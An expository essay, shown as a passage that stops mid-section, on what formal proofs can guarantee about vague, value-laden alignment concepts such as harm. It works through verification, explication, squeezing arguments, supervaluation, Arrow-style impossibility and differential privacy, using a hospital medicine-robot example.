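# Proofs about vague concepts in AI alignment, and the formal guarantees available for value-laden notions

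## What a formal guarantee is, and why vague concepts resist one

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its aims are stated in ordinary words, such as avoiding harm, not deceiving anyone and respecting human values. A mathematical proof cannot start from these words because it requires definitions exact enough to settle every case. A formal guarantee is a proof that a system meets a specification, always or with a bounded probability of failure, under stated assumptions. Engineers already have such guarantees for some circuits, compilers and operating-system kernels, but it is much less clear what a guarantee would mean for a concept like harm.

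Suppose a robot hands out medicine on a hospital ward. Its operators have told it not to harm patients, and they want a proof that it won't. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the inputs such a proof needs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. A program called a verifier then checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E*. If not, it usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) also describes verification as showing that a model satisfies a property, and recommends including the environment in the problem statement so that assumptions about it are explicit.

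In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. They call the environment part a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. Their safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. They explain that a safety proof usually needs the world model because, without one, it can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs (this prescription came in, that drawer opened), while harm depends on what happens to the patient afterwards.

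A modest version for the robot could have as its system model a controller that logs every release of paracetamol. The controller releases a new dose only if that dose plus the patient's logged total for the past 24 hours is at most 4 grams, the usual adult limit. In the world model, patients immediately swallow whatever the robot gives them and get paracetamol from nowhere else. The specification is *T*(*p*, *t*) ≤ 4 for every patient *p* and time *t*, where *T*(*p*, *t*) is the number of grams of paracetamol that *p* has swallowed in the 24 hours up to *t*.

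The proof is short. *T* starts at zero. Only a release can raise it, and the controller makes a release only when the new total would stay within 4. Between releases, *T* stays level or falls as old doses drop out of the 24-hour window. So *T* never exceeds 4. This holds for every possible sequence of prescriptions, including ones no tester would think to try, which is the main attraction of proof over testing. But the theorem is stated in terms of a dose limit and doesn't mention harm.

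### Three ways a true theorem can fail to deliver safety

Suppose the proof contains no mistake. Patients can still come to harm.

**The model of the system may be wrong.** The robot's gripper wears down and drops two tablets while the log records one. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for failures of this general sort in three programs that run across several machines and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the team searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on it. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. One server, for instance, was written as if a single call to the operating system would always return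 a client's entire request, and it crashed when only part of the request arrived. The sample was small, and all three systems were research prototypes. Still, the team also looked at known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many at the protocol level, so the proofs had a real benefit.

The world model may be wrong. For example, a visitor brings a patient a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and the controller has no information about it. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a case from payment software in which the verdict of correctness depended on a model of the environment that the developers had no mechanical way to check. They found one defect only when they tested against the payment provider's own sandbox, because the model, the code and the emulator were consistent with each other but didn't match reality.

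A proof can allow for some of this error in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly. With an error probability of one in a thousand per hour, it falls to about 49% over a month of hospital work (720 hours). The true probability may be a good deal higher, since a wrong model doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong dose, but the proof doesn't establish that.

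**The specification may not match what anyone meant.** Four grams a day can injure a frail patient with a damaged liver, and a robot that never opens its drawer satisfies the specification while the whole ward lies in pain. Software engineers distinguish verification, which evaluates whether a system satisfies its stated requirements, from validation, which tries to ensure that it is the right product for its purpose (*Software is infrastructure*, 2025). *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) describes a related gap between the behaviour that engineers prescribe where the machine meets the world and the effect they want in the world beyond.

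Specifications can be wrong even in pure arithmetic. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well AI models turn programming problems into formal specifications. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. A model wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepted 3 and 6. A verifier could then issue a valid certificate that an incorrect program meets this specification. In a related test, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models requirements together with code that violated them. A faithful specification should expose the violation, and each model's specifications did so in about a quarter of attempts. The more capable models wrote more specifications that were valid as formal text, without a matching gain in faithfulness.

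In both studies, though, someone could say what the right specification was. Anyone who knows what a common factor is can see that 3 and 6 share one. For harm, intent or human values, the specification is the hardest of the three inputs to get right because there is no agreed answer to check it against.

An early statement of the problem for AI is *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Its main example comes from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number, and people called schemes with proofs like this "provably secure". As MIRI points out, that security depended on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break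 the scheme much more easily by tricking the owner of the key into decrypting a chosen message.

To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. Decrypting means finding a square root modulo *n*, and when *n* is the product of two odd primes there are usually four. For example, if *n* is 77, the attacker can square 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and ask the owner to decrypt 23. If the owner returns 45, another root, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, so the attacker now has a factor of *n* and can read every message. If the owner returns 10 or 67, the attacker doesn't get a factor and tries again. Rabin's theorem is still true, and the attack depends on it, because when decryption is as hard as factoring, an owner who decrypts on request is helping to factor *n*.

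MIRI treats this as a case of formal requirements that left out something the attacker could do. One could equally call it a wrong world model, since the missing piece was a fact about the attacker, and the two kinds of failure are not always clearly distinct. The essay adds that security proofs usually ignore physical leaks such as a computer's power consumption, and that published proofs sometimes contain errors. An error in the proof is a separate problem, because the claimed theorem may then be false. For AI, the essay concludes that nobody can be fully certain that a formal specification of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, and MIRI expects friendliness to be much harder to specify than security. It does not advise against proofs, which it considers more precise than any other available method.

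### Vagueness, open texture and value-ladenness

The concept of "harm" has three properties that make it much harder to specify than "no common factor", and they are easy to confuse with one another.

A concept is vague if it has borderline cases that competent users cannot settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Neither measuring him nor analysing the word "tall" will settle the question. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "tall" as "taller than *t*", with the threshold *t* left open. It adds that vague words, such as "intelligent", often also leave open which features count and how to weigh them. Harm is vague in both respects. An hour of mild nausea after a tablet is a borderline case, and the word does not specify how to weigh nausea against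 lost sleep or a shorter life. Dalrymple and colleagues also call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases where it is controversial whether a person has come to harm.

Anyone can remove the borderline cases by fixing a threshold, say 185 centimetres for "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this with the example of a two-headed man who loses one head, where it is unclear whether he has been decapitated. We can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but on the encyclopedia's account we would then be answering a different question that only sounds the same.

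Open texture concerns cases nobody has met yet. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the term in 1945, imagined an ordinary cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. "Cat" gives little trouble in daily life, but speakers have never settled whether the word applies to an animal like this. According to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*, a study of Waismann's idea, more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. However carefully someone writes a rule, a case may turn up that they never considered. For example, speakers have never had to decide whether a new drug harms a patient on the ward if it permanently changes what she wants, so that she no longer minds being ill.

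A concept is value-laden if its application depends partly on what people judge good, bad or acceptable. Suppose a robot could give a dying patient a dose of morphine that will ease her pain and probably shorten her life by a day. Two nurses agree on these facts but disagree about whether the robot would harm her by giving it. Each may be sure of her answer, without the hesitation that marks a borderline case. They disagree because one gives more weight to comfort and the other to living longer.

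"Tall" is vague but not value-laden, since calling someone tall does not express approval. The example is slightly imperfect because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the height a person regards as ideal has some influence on whom they call tall. "Heap", said of sand, would also work. A precise term can still be value-laden. If a hospital declares a risk acceptable whenever it is below one in ten thousand, no borderline cases remain, but somebody had to judge that one in ten thousand was good enough.

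Harm has all three properties, yet a formal specification of it must classify every state in the world model, including those that competent speakers can't classify. Whoever writes the specification therefore replaces the informal concept with an exact one for some stated purpose, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication.

### Reward functions and structural causal models

Formal treatments of value-laden notions rely mostly on two pieces of mathematics. One is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that could come next. For the robot, a state might record the time and each patient's last dose, and the actions might be to give a dose or to call a nurse. A reward function *r* assigns a number to each state and action to represent what the robot should pursue. The robot looks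 for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In a single step, for example, giving a painkiller might bring relief with probability 0.99, worth 1, and an allergic reaction with probability 0.01, worth −50. Its expected reward is then 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so if calling a nurse is worth 0.3, the robot gives the drug. If the reaction is worth −100 instead, the expected reward drops to −0.01 and the robot calls the nurse. The patient and the drug are the same in both cases, and no measurement could show whether −50 or −100 is right.

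Dalrymple and colleagues mention that reward functions typically cannot express questions about what would have happened otherwise, though a designer might want properties that depend on the answers. The usual tool for these questions is a structural causal model, which is a set of variables linked by equations that state how each one is determined. Let *A* be 1 if a patient is allergic to penicillin, *G* be 1 if the robot gives it to her, and *R* be 1 if she has a reaction, with the equation *R* = *A* × *G*. Suppose the robot gives her the drug and she reacts. To work out whether she would have reacted if the robot had not given it, we first use what happened to infer the unknowns. She reacted, so *A* = 1. We then set *G* to 0, whatever normally determines it, and leave the other equations alone. Recomputing gives *R* = 0, so she would not have reacted. Now suppose a nurse gives the penicillin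 whenever the robot does not. Her variable is *N* = 1 − *G*, and the reaction becomes *R* = *A* × (*G* + *N*). The same steps now give *R* = 1, so the patient would have reacted anyway. We can calculate exactly whether she would have reacted, but we cannot tell from the equations alone whether the robot harmed her.

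## How a theorem can be about an informal concept

A theorem about equations applies to harm only if we also accept a bridging assumption, which is an unproved claim that a formal definition or model matches the informal concept or the real world. Philosophers and logicians have found four main ways to connect a theorem to an informal concept, and each needs a different assumption.

### Explication

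Carnap's method is to replace the informal concept. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, we first use examples to clarify which uses of the old concept (the explicandum) matter, and then propose a new concept (the explicatum) for those uses. Carnap judged an explicatum by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness (whether it helps people state laws and prove theorems) and simplicity. All four are matters of degree, and simplicity counts only once the other three are satisfactory.

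Alan Turing's 1936 account of computability is a good example of explication. The informal concept is a function whose values a person could work out by following fixed rules, without any insight. Turing replaced it with a function that an imaginary machine can compute. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite list. At each step it reads a cell and, following a finite table of instructions, may write a new symbol, move one cell left or right, and switch to another of its finitely many internal states. A function is Turing-computable if some table makes the machine stop with the right answer for every input. *Wittgenstein, Carnap, and Turing* (Floyd 2012) points out that Carnap never mentioned Turing in his published writings.

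Turing's definition does well on all four criteria. It is exact, and it is simple enough to state in a few sentences. It is also fruitful, since Turing used it to prove that no machine can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. Without an exact definition, people could show that a procedure existed by producing one, but they had no way to rule out every possible procedure. The definition is also similar to the informal concept, since it includes every function that people are known to have computed by fixed rules. It departs from ordinary speech by also including functions that would take billions of years to compute. Carnap permitted such differences, and gave the example of biologists who stopped classing whales as fish, which went against common usage but helped research.

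The unproved step in explication is the claim that the new concept, the explicatum, is similar enough to the old one for the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no explicatum can be the "correct" one, and we have to compare candidates in a language that belongs to none of them. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise, so they disappear when stated exactly.

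His work on scientific confirmation supports this reply. Suppose a blood test raises the probability that a patient has an allergy from 1% to 10%. The result confirms that she has it if "confirm" means "make more probable", but not if it means "make probable". Mixing these two meanings led to an earlier paradox in which every statement seemed to confirm every other, and separating them removes it. But the reply is less convincing on the hospital ward, where a family asking whether the robot will harm a patient is not confused about language, and a theorem about a limit of 4 grams doesn't answer their question.

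Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A definition of harm that kept all the vagueness of the ordinary word would support very few proofs. Defining harm as exceeding a dose limit allows a proof of a few lines but omits most of what people mean by harm.

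### Squeezing arguments

The logician Georg Kreisel thought that mathematics could sometimes do better than replacing an informal concept with a formal one. He believed that familiar concepts often look hopelessly ambiguous at first, and that a few basic distinctions are then enough to get decisive results. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, report that he called such a result a "philosophical proof". His best-known example, from the 1960s, became the model for what philosophers call squeezing arguments.

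Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general form. Let *I* be the set of things that fall under an informal concept. We look for an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for the concept, and call the set of things that meet it *S*. We also look for an exact condition that is clearly necessary, and call its set *N*. Then

*S* ⊆ *I* ⊆ *N*,

where "⊆" means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. This much is easy even for very vague concepts. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. But suppose we can also prove that *N* ⊆ *S*. Since *S* and *N* are both exact, this can be an ordinary mathematical theorem. The three sets must then be identical, so the informal concept has exactly the same boundary as the two formal ones.

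Kreisel applied this to the logical validity of arguments in a first-order language, which has words such as "not", "and", "all" and "some", together with names and predicates. (We leave out the symbol for identity, which needs a small adjustment.) Informally, an argument is valid in virtue of its form if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things the world contains and whatever the names and predicates refer to. This definition is inexact. For example, it does not specify how large a collection of things we may consider, and set theorists describe some extraordinarily large ones.

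For *S*, Kreisel uses the arguments derivable in a standard proof system. Each rule preserves truth under every reinterpretation, and so does any chain of rules. Every derivable argument is therefore valid in the informal sense.

It takes *N* to be the set of arguments with no countermodel in the natural numbers. A countermodel is a reinterpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The argument "Some patients are diabetic, some patients are elderly, so some patients are both" has one, because we can read "patient" as "number", "diabetic" as "even" and "elderly" as "odd". Some numbers are even and some are odd, but none is both, so the argument is invalid. Any argument with a countermodel like this is clearly invalid, even if we are unsure about very large collections. So every valid argument is in *N*.

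The remaining step follows from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Its usual proof shows that if an argument has no derivation, we can build a countermodel for it out of the natural numbers. So an argument with no such countermodel has a derivation, which gives *N* ⊆ *S*. The informal definition left the size of the world open, but this makes no difference to which arguments are valid.

Smith warns against reading Kreisel's argument as a result about our intuitive notion of validity, as the philosopher Hartry Field presented it, because Smith doubts that there is a single such notion. Untrained intuition doesn't settle whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether a contradiction implies that the moon is made of cheese. Under the informal definition, the first argument is invalid, because we may reinterpret "water" and "H₂O" separately, and the second is valid,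 because a contradiction is never true. Someone therefore had to sharpen the concept before the squeeze could begin, and could have sharpened it differently. For example, some logicians require the premises of a valid argument to be relevant to its conclusion. Smith claims that we can stop sharpening well before we reach an exact definition, and that the mathematics then settles the rest.

A squeezing argument therefore requires us to accept without proof that the sharpened concept is the one we care about, that *S* is sufficient for it, and that *N* is necessary for it.

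### Does a squeezing argument count as a proof?

Church's thesis is a harder test. According to the thesis, the functions that a person could compute by following an algorithm are exactly the recursive functions, which logicians define by combining simple operations, such as adding 1, in specified ways. Most mathematicians accept the thesis because nobody has found a counterexample and because very different definitions of computability, including Turing's, have all picked out the same functions. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, defends the minority view that we can prove it.

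The sufficient condition is easy. If a function is recursive, a Turing machine computes it, and a patient person with enough paper could follow that machine's instructions. The main difficulty is finding a necessary condition. Turing had already noted some limits. An algorithm can't use infinitely many symbols, since some would be too alike to tell apart, and no single step can require a person to take in an unlimited area of the page or jump an unlimited distance across it. But Turing's machine has a tape of fixed shape, while people who calculate by hand insert new pages and throw old ones away. Smith therefore uses a looser condition, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky worked out in the 1950s.

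In their version the cells form a network in which each cell links to at most a fixed number of others. At each step the procedure works on one patch of the network. It can replace that patch with a new one, including new cells and links, and then move to another patch nearby. It follows a finite list of instructions. Each algorithm must have some limit on the size of its patches and the length of its moves, but the limit can be as large as we like, so a single step could rework a patch the size of a galaxy. The condition therefore allows procedures that no person could carry out, which is acceptable because a necessary condition only has to avoid excluding any real algorithm. Smith argues for each requirement that someone with limited powers of attention couldn't use a procedure that broke it.

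The last step is a theorem that every function computed by such a procedure is recursive. Everything in the procedure is finite, so a single number can encode its whole state, and simple arithmetic gives the number for the state after *j* steps. To find the function's value, we search for the first *j* at which the procedure has stopped and decode the output. The definition of the recursive functions permits this kind of search, which proves the theorem and completes the squeeze.

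Timothy Chow objected in 2016 that not all of this is mathematics. He was replying to Richard Heck, who had appealed to squeezing arguments in general, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics (quoted in Heck 2016, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*). Chow accepted that mathematicians can prove things about every exact set that lies between *S* and the outer set. But to conclude anything about the informal concept, he said, we have to affirm that it stands in some relation to those sets, and that step is not mathematical. Heck answered that we only need to argue for the two inclusions, and that such arguments can be mathematical without being formal. Mathematicians, after all, proved facts about continuity long before anyone had defined it rigorously.

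Smith gives another example that supports Heck. A function is primitive recursive if we can compute it using only loops whose length we know before they start. We can list the recipes for all such functions of one number, and call the functions *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Now let *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. Anyone can compute *g* by finding recipe number *n*, running it on *n* and adding 1. But *g* is not on the list, because it differs from each *f*ₙ at *n*. So some computable functions are not primitive recursive. Textbooks call this a theorem, although "computable" here is the informal notion.

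Chow and Heck disagree partly about how to use the word "mathematical". Both accept that someone has to judge the inclusions, which a computer can't do by checking a derivation. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for overseeing AI agents with Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. A human checks whether the question was the right one, and the verifier checks the answer.

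A concept may also shift while we are proving things about it. Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, examine how far mathematical concepts have open texture, and they link mathematics' resistance to it with the importance of rigorous proof. The philosopher Imre Lakatos discussed a famous example at length, Euler's formula for polyhedra: the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The word "polyhedron" had no settled use that determined whether the hollow cube was a counterexample or not a polyhedron at all, so mathematicians had to choose a definition before they could prove the formula rigorously. Church's thesis may be a similar case. We may find Smith's necessary condition obvious partly because decades of work with Turing machines have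 shaped what we now mean by "algorithm". That wouldn't make his argument wrong, but it would make it less of a discovery about what people meant by the word before 1936.

### Trying to squeeze harm

Let *H* be the set of outcomes in which the robot's dose harms the patient, *D* the set in which she dies of the dose, and *W* the set in which she is worse off in some respect. It seems safe to write *D* ⊆ *H* ⊆ *W*, which makes membership in *D* sufficient for harm and membership in *W* necessary.

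Even this needs repair. The nurse who approves of morphine for a dying patient doesn't think that every death from a dose is a harm, so *D* should include only patients who wanted to live and would otherwise have recovered. *W* needs a baseline, since "worse off" could mean worse than before the dose or worse than the patient would have been without it, but we can include both. Computability needed repairs too, and the repairs here are not the main problem.

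To complete the squeeze we would have to prove that *W* ⊆ *D*, so that every patient who is worse off in any respect dies of the dose. A patient with a sore arm after an injection is a counterexample. Adding permanent blindness to *D* and removing very brief discomfort from *W* would bring the two sets closer together, but no such changes can make them equal. Consider a case that competent speakers can't settle, such as an hour of mild nausea. *D* can't contain it, because then it would be unclear whether everything in *D* is a harm, and *W* can't leave it out, because then it would be unclear whether every harm is in *W*. The case must therefore be in *W* and not in *D*, so *W* ⊆ *D* is false. A squeezing argument with uncontroversial premises can succeed only if the concept has no borderline cases, as with validity and computability, which merely seemed to have them.

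The same reasoning applies when people disagree because of their values. Each nurse is sure about the morphine, but both answers are controversial, so this case also falls in the gap. A hospital could sharpen its definition of harm until it settled every case. All the value judgments would then be made in choosing the definition, and the theorem would add nothing to them.

The two inclusions are still useful separately. If the robot provably never causes an outcome in *W*, then it never harms anyone, and we have proved this without defining harm. If a verifier finds a run of the system that ends in *D*, then the system can cause harm, and nobody needs to argue about the definition before fixing it. The inclusions also give bounds on probability:

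P(*D*) ≤ P(*H*) ≤ P(*W*).

Suppose the world model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outcome in *D* and a 20% chance of one in *W*. The probability of harm is somewhere between these, which is not very informative. If everyone on the ward agrees that discomfort lasting under ten minutes, with no later effects, is not a harm, removing those outcomes from *W* might reduce the upper bound to 3%. People can therefore narrow the range by agreeing on some easy cases, without settling the hard ones.

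The upper bound has a practical drawback, because nearly all medicine makes someone worse off in some respect. A robot that had to avoid *W* completely could never give an injection. Withholding one could also leave a patient worse off than if she had received it, so the robot might have no permitted action.

### Supervaluation

Bounds alone treat every case between *D* and *W* the same way. Supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed as an account of vagueness in the 1970s, retains more information. A way of making a concept exact is admissible if it agrees with the clear cases and with the obvious connections between cases. A claim counts as true if it holds under every admissible way of making the concept exact, false if it fails under every one, and neither otherwise.

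Suppose that nausea is the only side effect that matters, and that the admissible definitions of harm all have the form "nausea lasting more than *t* hours", with *t* anywhere from half an hour to four hours. If the robot's drug provably never causes more than 20 minutes of nausea, then "the robot harms nobody" is true. If the drug always causes five hours of nausea, the claim is false. If it always causes two hours, the claim is neither true nor false. To prove the first result, we only need to check the strictest definition, *t* = ½, because a drug that passes it passes all the others.

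The method also lets us prove statements about cases that are individually unsettled. "If one hour of nausea is a harm, then so is two hours" is true under every definition, even when nobody can say whether one hour is a harm. Comparisons can work the same way. Suppose drug A gives three patients 1, 2 and 3 hours of nausea, while drug B gives them 20 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours. For every *t*, drug B causes no more harms than drug A, and for some *t* it causes fewer. We can prove this without knowing how many harms either drug causes. Such a comparison may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a new version of a system is at least as safe as the old one.

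The choice of admissible definitions remains unproved. Someone who gets migraines might object to a minimum of half an hour because 15 minutes can be a harm. If we admit a 15-minute threshold, the guarantee no longer holds for the drug that causes 20 minutes of nausea. "Admissible" is also vague, so some of the original difficulty returns. Open texture is a further problem because definitions that work well for nausea may not sensibly classify a drug that changes what the patient wants.

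Philosophers have also objected to one of the method's consequences. Every definition sets some exact length of time at which nausea starts to be a harm, so the method counts "there is an exact threshold" as true without counting any particular length as the threshold. This sounds odd as a description of how we use words, but it matters less for safety, where the aim is a conclusion that holds whichever definition turns out to be appropriate.

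A more practical difficulty is that people's values can conflict. If we treat each nurse's view as an admissible definition of harm and require the robot to satisfy both, no action qualifies, because on one view giving the morphine harms the dying patient, and on the other withholding it does. The method correctly detects the nurses' disagreement, but the robot must still either give the morphine or withhold it.

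### Axioms that any definition must satisfy

We can also limit the possible definitions by writing down conditions that any acceptable one must meet. We then try to prove that exactly one definition meets them, or that none does.

Alfred Tarski's work on truth contains a result of each kind. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe how he started from the informal idea that a sentence is true if it corresponds to the facts, and drew from it a condition of "material adequacy". For every sentence in the language under study, a definition of truth must imply a statement like this one:

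"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

It follows that only one way of classifying the sentences meets the condition. Suppose two definitions, true₁ and true₂, both meet it. Then "Snow is white" is true₁ if and only if snow is white, and snow is white if and only if "Snow is white" is true₂. The same goes for every other sentence, so the two definitions always agree.

Suppose a language can refer to its own sentences and define its own word "true". It then contains a sentence *L*: "*L* is not true". The condition implies that *L* is true if and only if *L* is not true, which is a contradiction. So no definition of truth within that language can meet the condition. Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth for one language inside a richer one.

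We can see the same thing happen with a value-laden notion. Suppose a hospital wants to rank three side effects by how bad they are, based on the opinions of three nurses. It sets two conditions. If most nurses think one effect is worse than another, the ranking must agree. And "worse than" must not go round in a circle. The nurses list the effects from worst to mildest:

| Nurse | Worst | Middle | Mildest |
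|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | nausea | insomnia | rash |
| Ben | insomnia | rash | nausea |
| Carla | rash | nausea | insomnia |

Ana and Carla think nausea is worse than insomnia. Ana and Ben think insomnia is worse than a rash. Ben and Carla think a rash is worse than nausea. The majority's opinions form a cycle, so no ranking meets both conditions. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general theorem in 1951. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: the rule must follow unanimous opinion, rank any two options using only how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person. The impossibility theorems about fairness in prediction have the same general form.

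The unproved step here is the claim that any acceptable definition must satisfy the axioms. If we grant it, a uniqueness theorem rules out every definition but one. This doesn't prove that the remaining definition is acceptable, because the axioms may have left out something important. An impossibility theorem assumes less, because it shows only that several demands can't all be met. Anyone who claims to meet them all is mistaken, whatever the concept turns out to mean. People usually respond by giving up one of the axioms, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The hospital might decide that majority opinion shouldn't always win, because Carla has seen much more of these side effects than the others.

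### Formalizing a concept in order to understand it

Many alignment researchers have a more modest reason to formalize than transferring a proved result to an informal concept. It helps them think. *Deconfusion*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, quotes MIRI's 2018 research update, which describes being deconfused about a topic as being able to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Some contributors treat formalization as a test of this. They say that if you really understand a concept, writing it down as mathematics shouldn't take much more work, and that failing to do so shows you are still confused.

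Other arguments on LessWrong and the EA Forum are about safety itself. Tests on today's systems may not predict how a much more capable system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. A theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold, so it could cover more capable systems and perhaps the successors they build. Defenders of theorems think this advantage matters most if there is only one chance to get things right, and accept that it matters less if AI improves slowly and developers can learn from their mistakes.

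Critics reply that anyone who thinks there is only one chance should work on getting more. They also doubt the assumptions. They imagine a team proving that its training process leads to a safe system, but the proof assumes that training follows a smooth curve. Real training moves in small separate steps, and one of them takes the system in a different direction. Defenders answer that theorists should therefore work in stages, starting with weak assumptions and testing whether they hold in practice before building on the result. They add that even a conditional theorem can be worth having. Suppose we could prove that a system is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but mathematicians have so much evidence for it that the theorem would be very reassuring. A bridging assumption can therefore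 deserve confidence without being proved, although the evidence for most claims about human values is much weaker than the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture.

One critic remarks that formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), alignment researcher Adam Shimi describes how the formulation can go wrong. In the first trap, "obsessive formalization", a researcher tired of vague arguments rushes to write down a definition and then studies it instead of the concept. The researcher is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they never properly check whether the definition fits. Shimi admits to having done this with goal-directedness (acting as if in pursuit of a goal) until a colleague pointed it out.

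The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Shimi thinks good formal work on alignment concepts mostly needs simple tools, such as graphs and basic probability. Researchers should prefer a more accurate definition to a more elegant one, and there is little point in generalizing far beyond the cases that matter.

Most of his remedies are ways to find out that a definition is wrong. One is to imagine that it has already failed and ask where. He tried this on his own formalization of goal-directedness by looking for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also recommends building several toy models that contradict each other, so that nobody can settle on one without further thought. He also suggests formalizing the concept for one application at a time and trying to unify the results later. A commenter adds that this works only with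 several applications, usually at least three, and compares it to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from different places. The advice given for choosing applications is to make them as different as possible while they still seem to involve the same concept.

A hospital might use a definition of harm to set dose limits in advance, to decide who is responsible after an accident, and to compare two drugs. A dose limit needs a threshold, responsibility depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a comparison may need only a ranking. If one definition served all three uses, that would be some evidence that it captured more than its author's convenience. If none did, the hospital would have learned that the word "harm" covers several concepts, much as Carnap found with "confirm".

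Shimi expects his advice to be bad for some people, such as philosophers and social scientists, who often distrust formal models and should probably build more of them. He also doesn't think a successful formalization is ever safe from revision. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) repeats that what matters is deconfusion rather than formalization. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replies that Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality, which includes structural causal models, achieved both. Shimi agrees that this is a strong example but points out that Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, later argued that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted.

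## Privacy and fairness: two values with mathematical definitions

Differential privacy is probably the most successful formal definition of a value-laden notion. Companies and government agencies use it to publish data, and its theorems cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers also found several plausible conditions for fairness in prediction, but then proved that a predictor can almost never meet them all.

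### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this goal is unachievable. Suppose a colleague knows that Ana is five centimetres shorter than the country's average nurse. If a survey publishes the average height of nurses, the colleague learns Ana's height, even if she never took part.

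Dwork's response was to measure only the added risk that a person runs by taking part. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave the exact definition in 2006, under the name ε-indistinguishability. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something, with some randomness in what it publishes. Let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Then *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

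Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. When ε is small, whatever the procedure publishes would have been almost as likely if that one person had given different data.

A survey method called randomized response is the simplest example. A hospital asks its 1,000 nurses whether they have ever taken medicine from the ward for themselves. Each nurse privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A nurse who has taken medicine therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a nurse who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and for "no" the factor is also 3 with the roles reversed, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If a manager thought there was a 10% chance that a nurse had taken medicine,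 her "yes" would raise this to only 25%, because the odds would go from 1:9 to 3:9.

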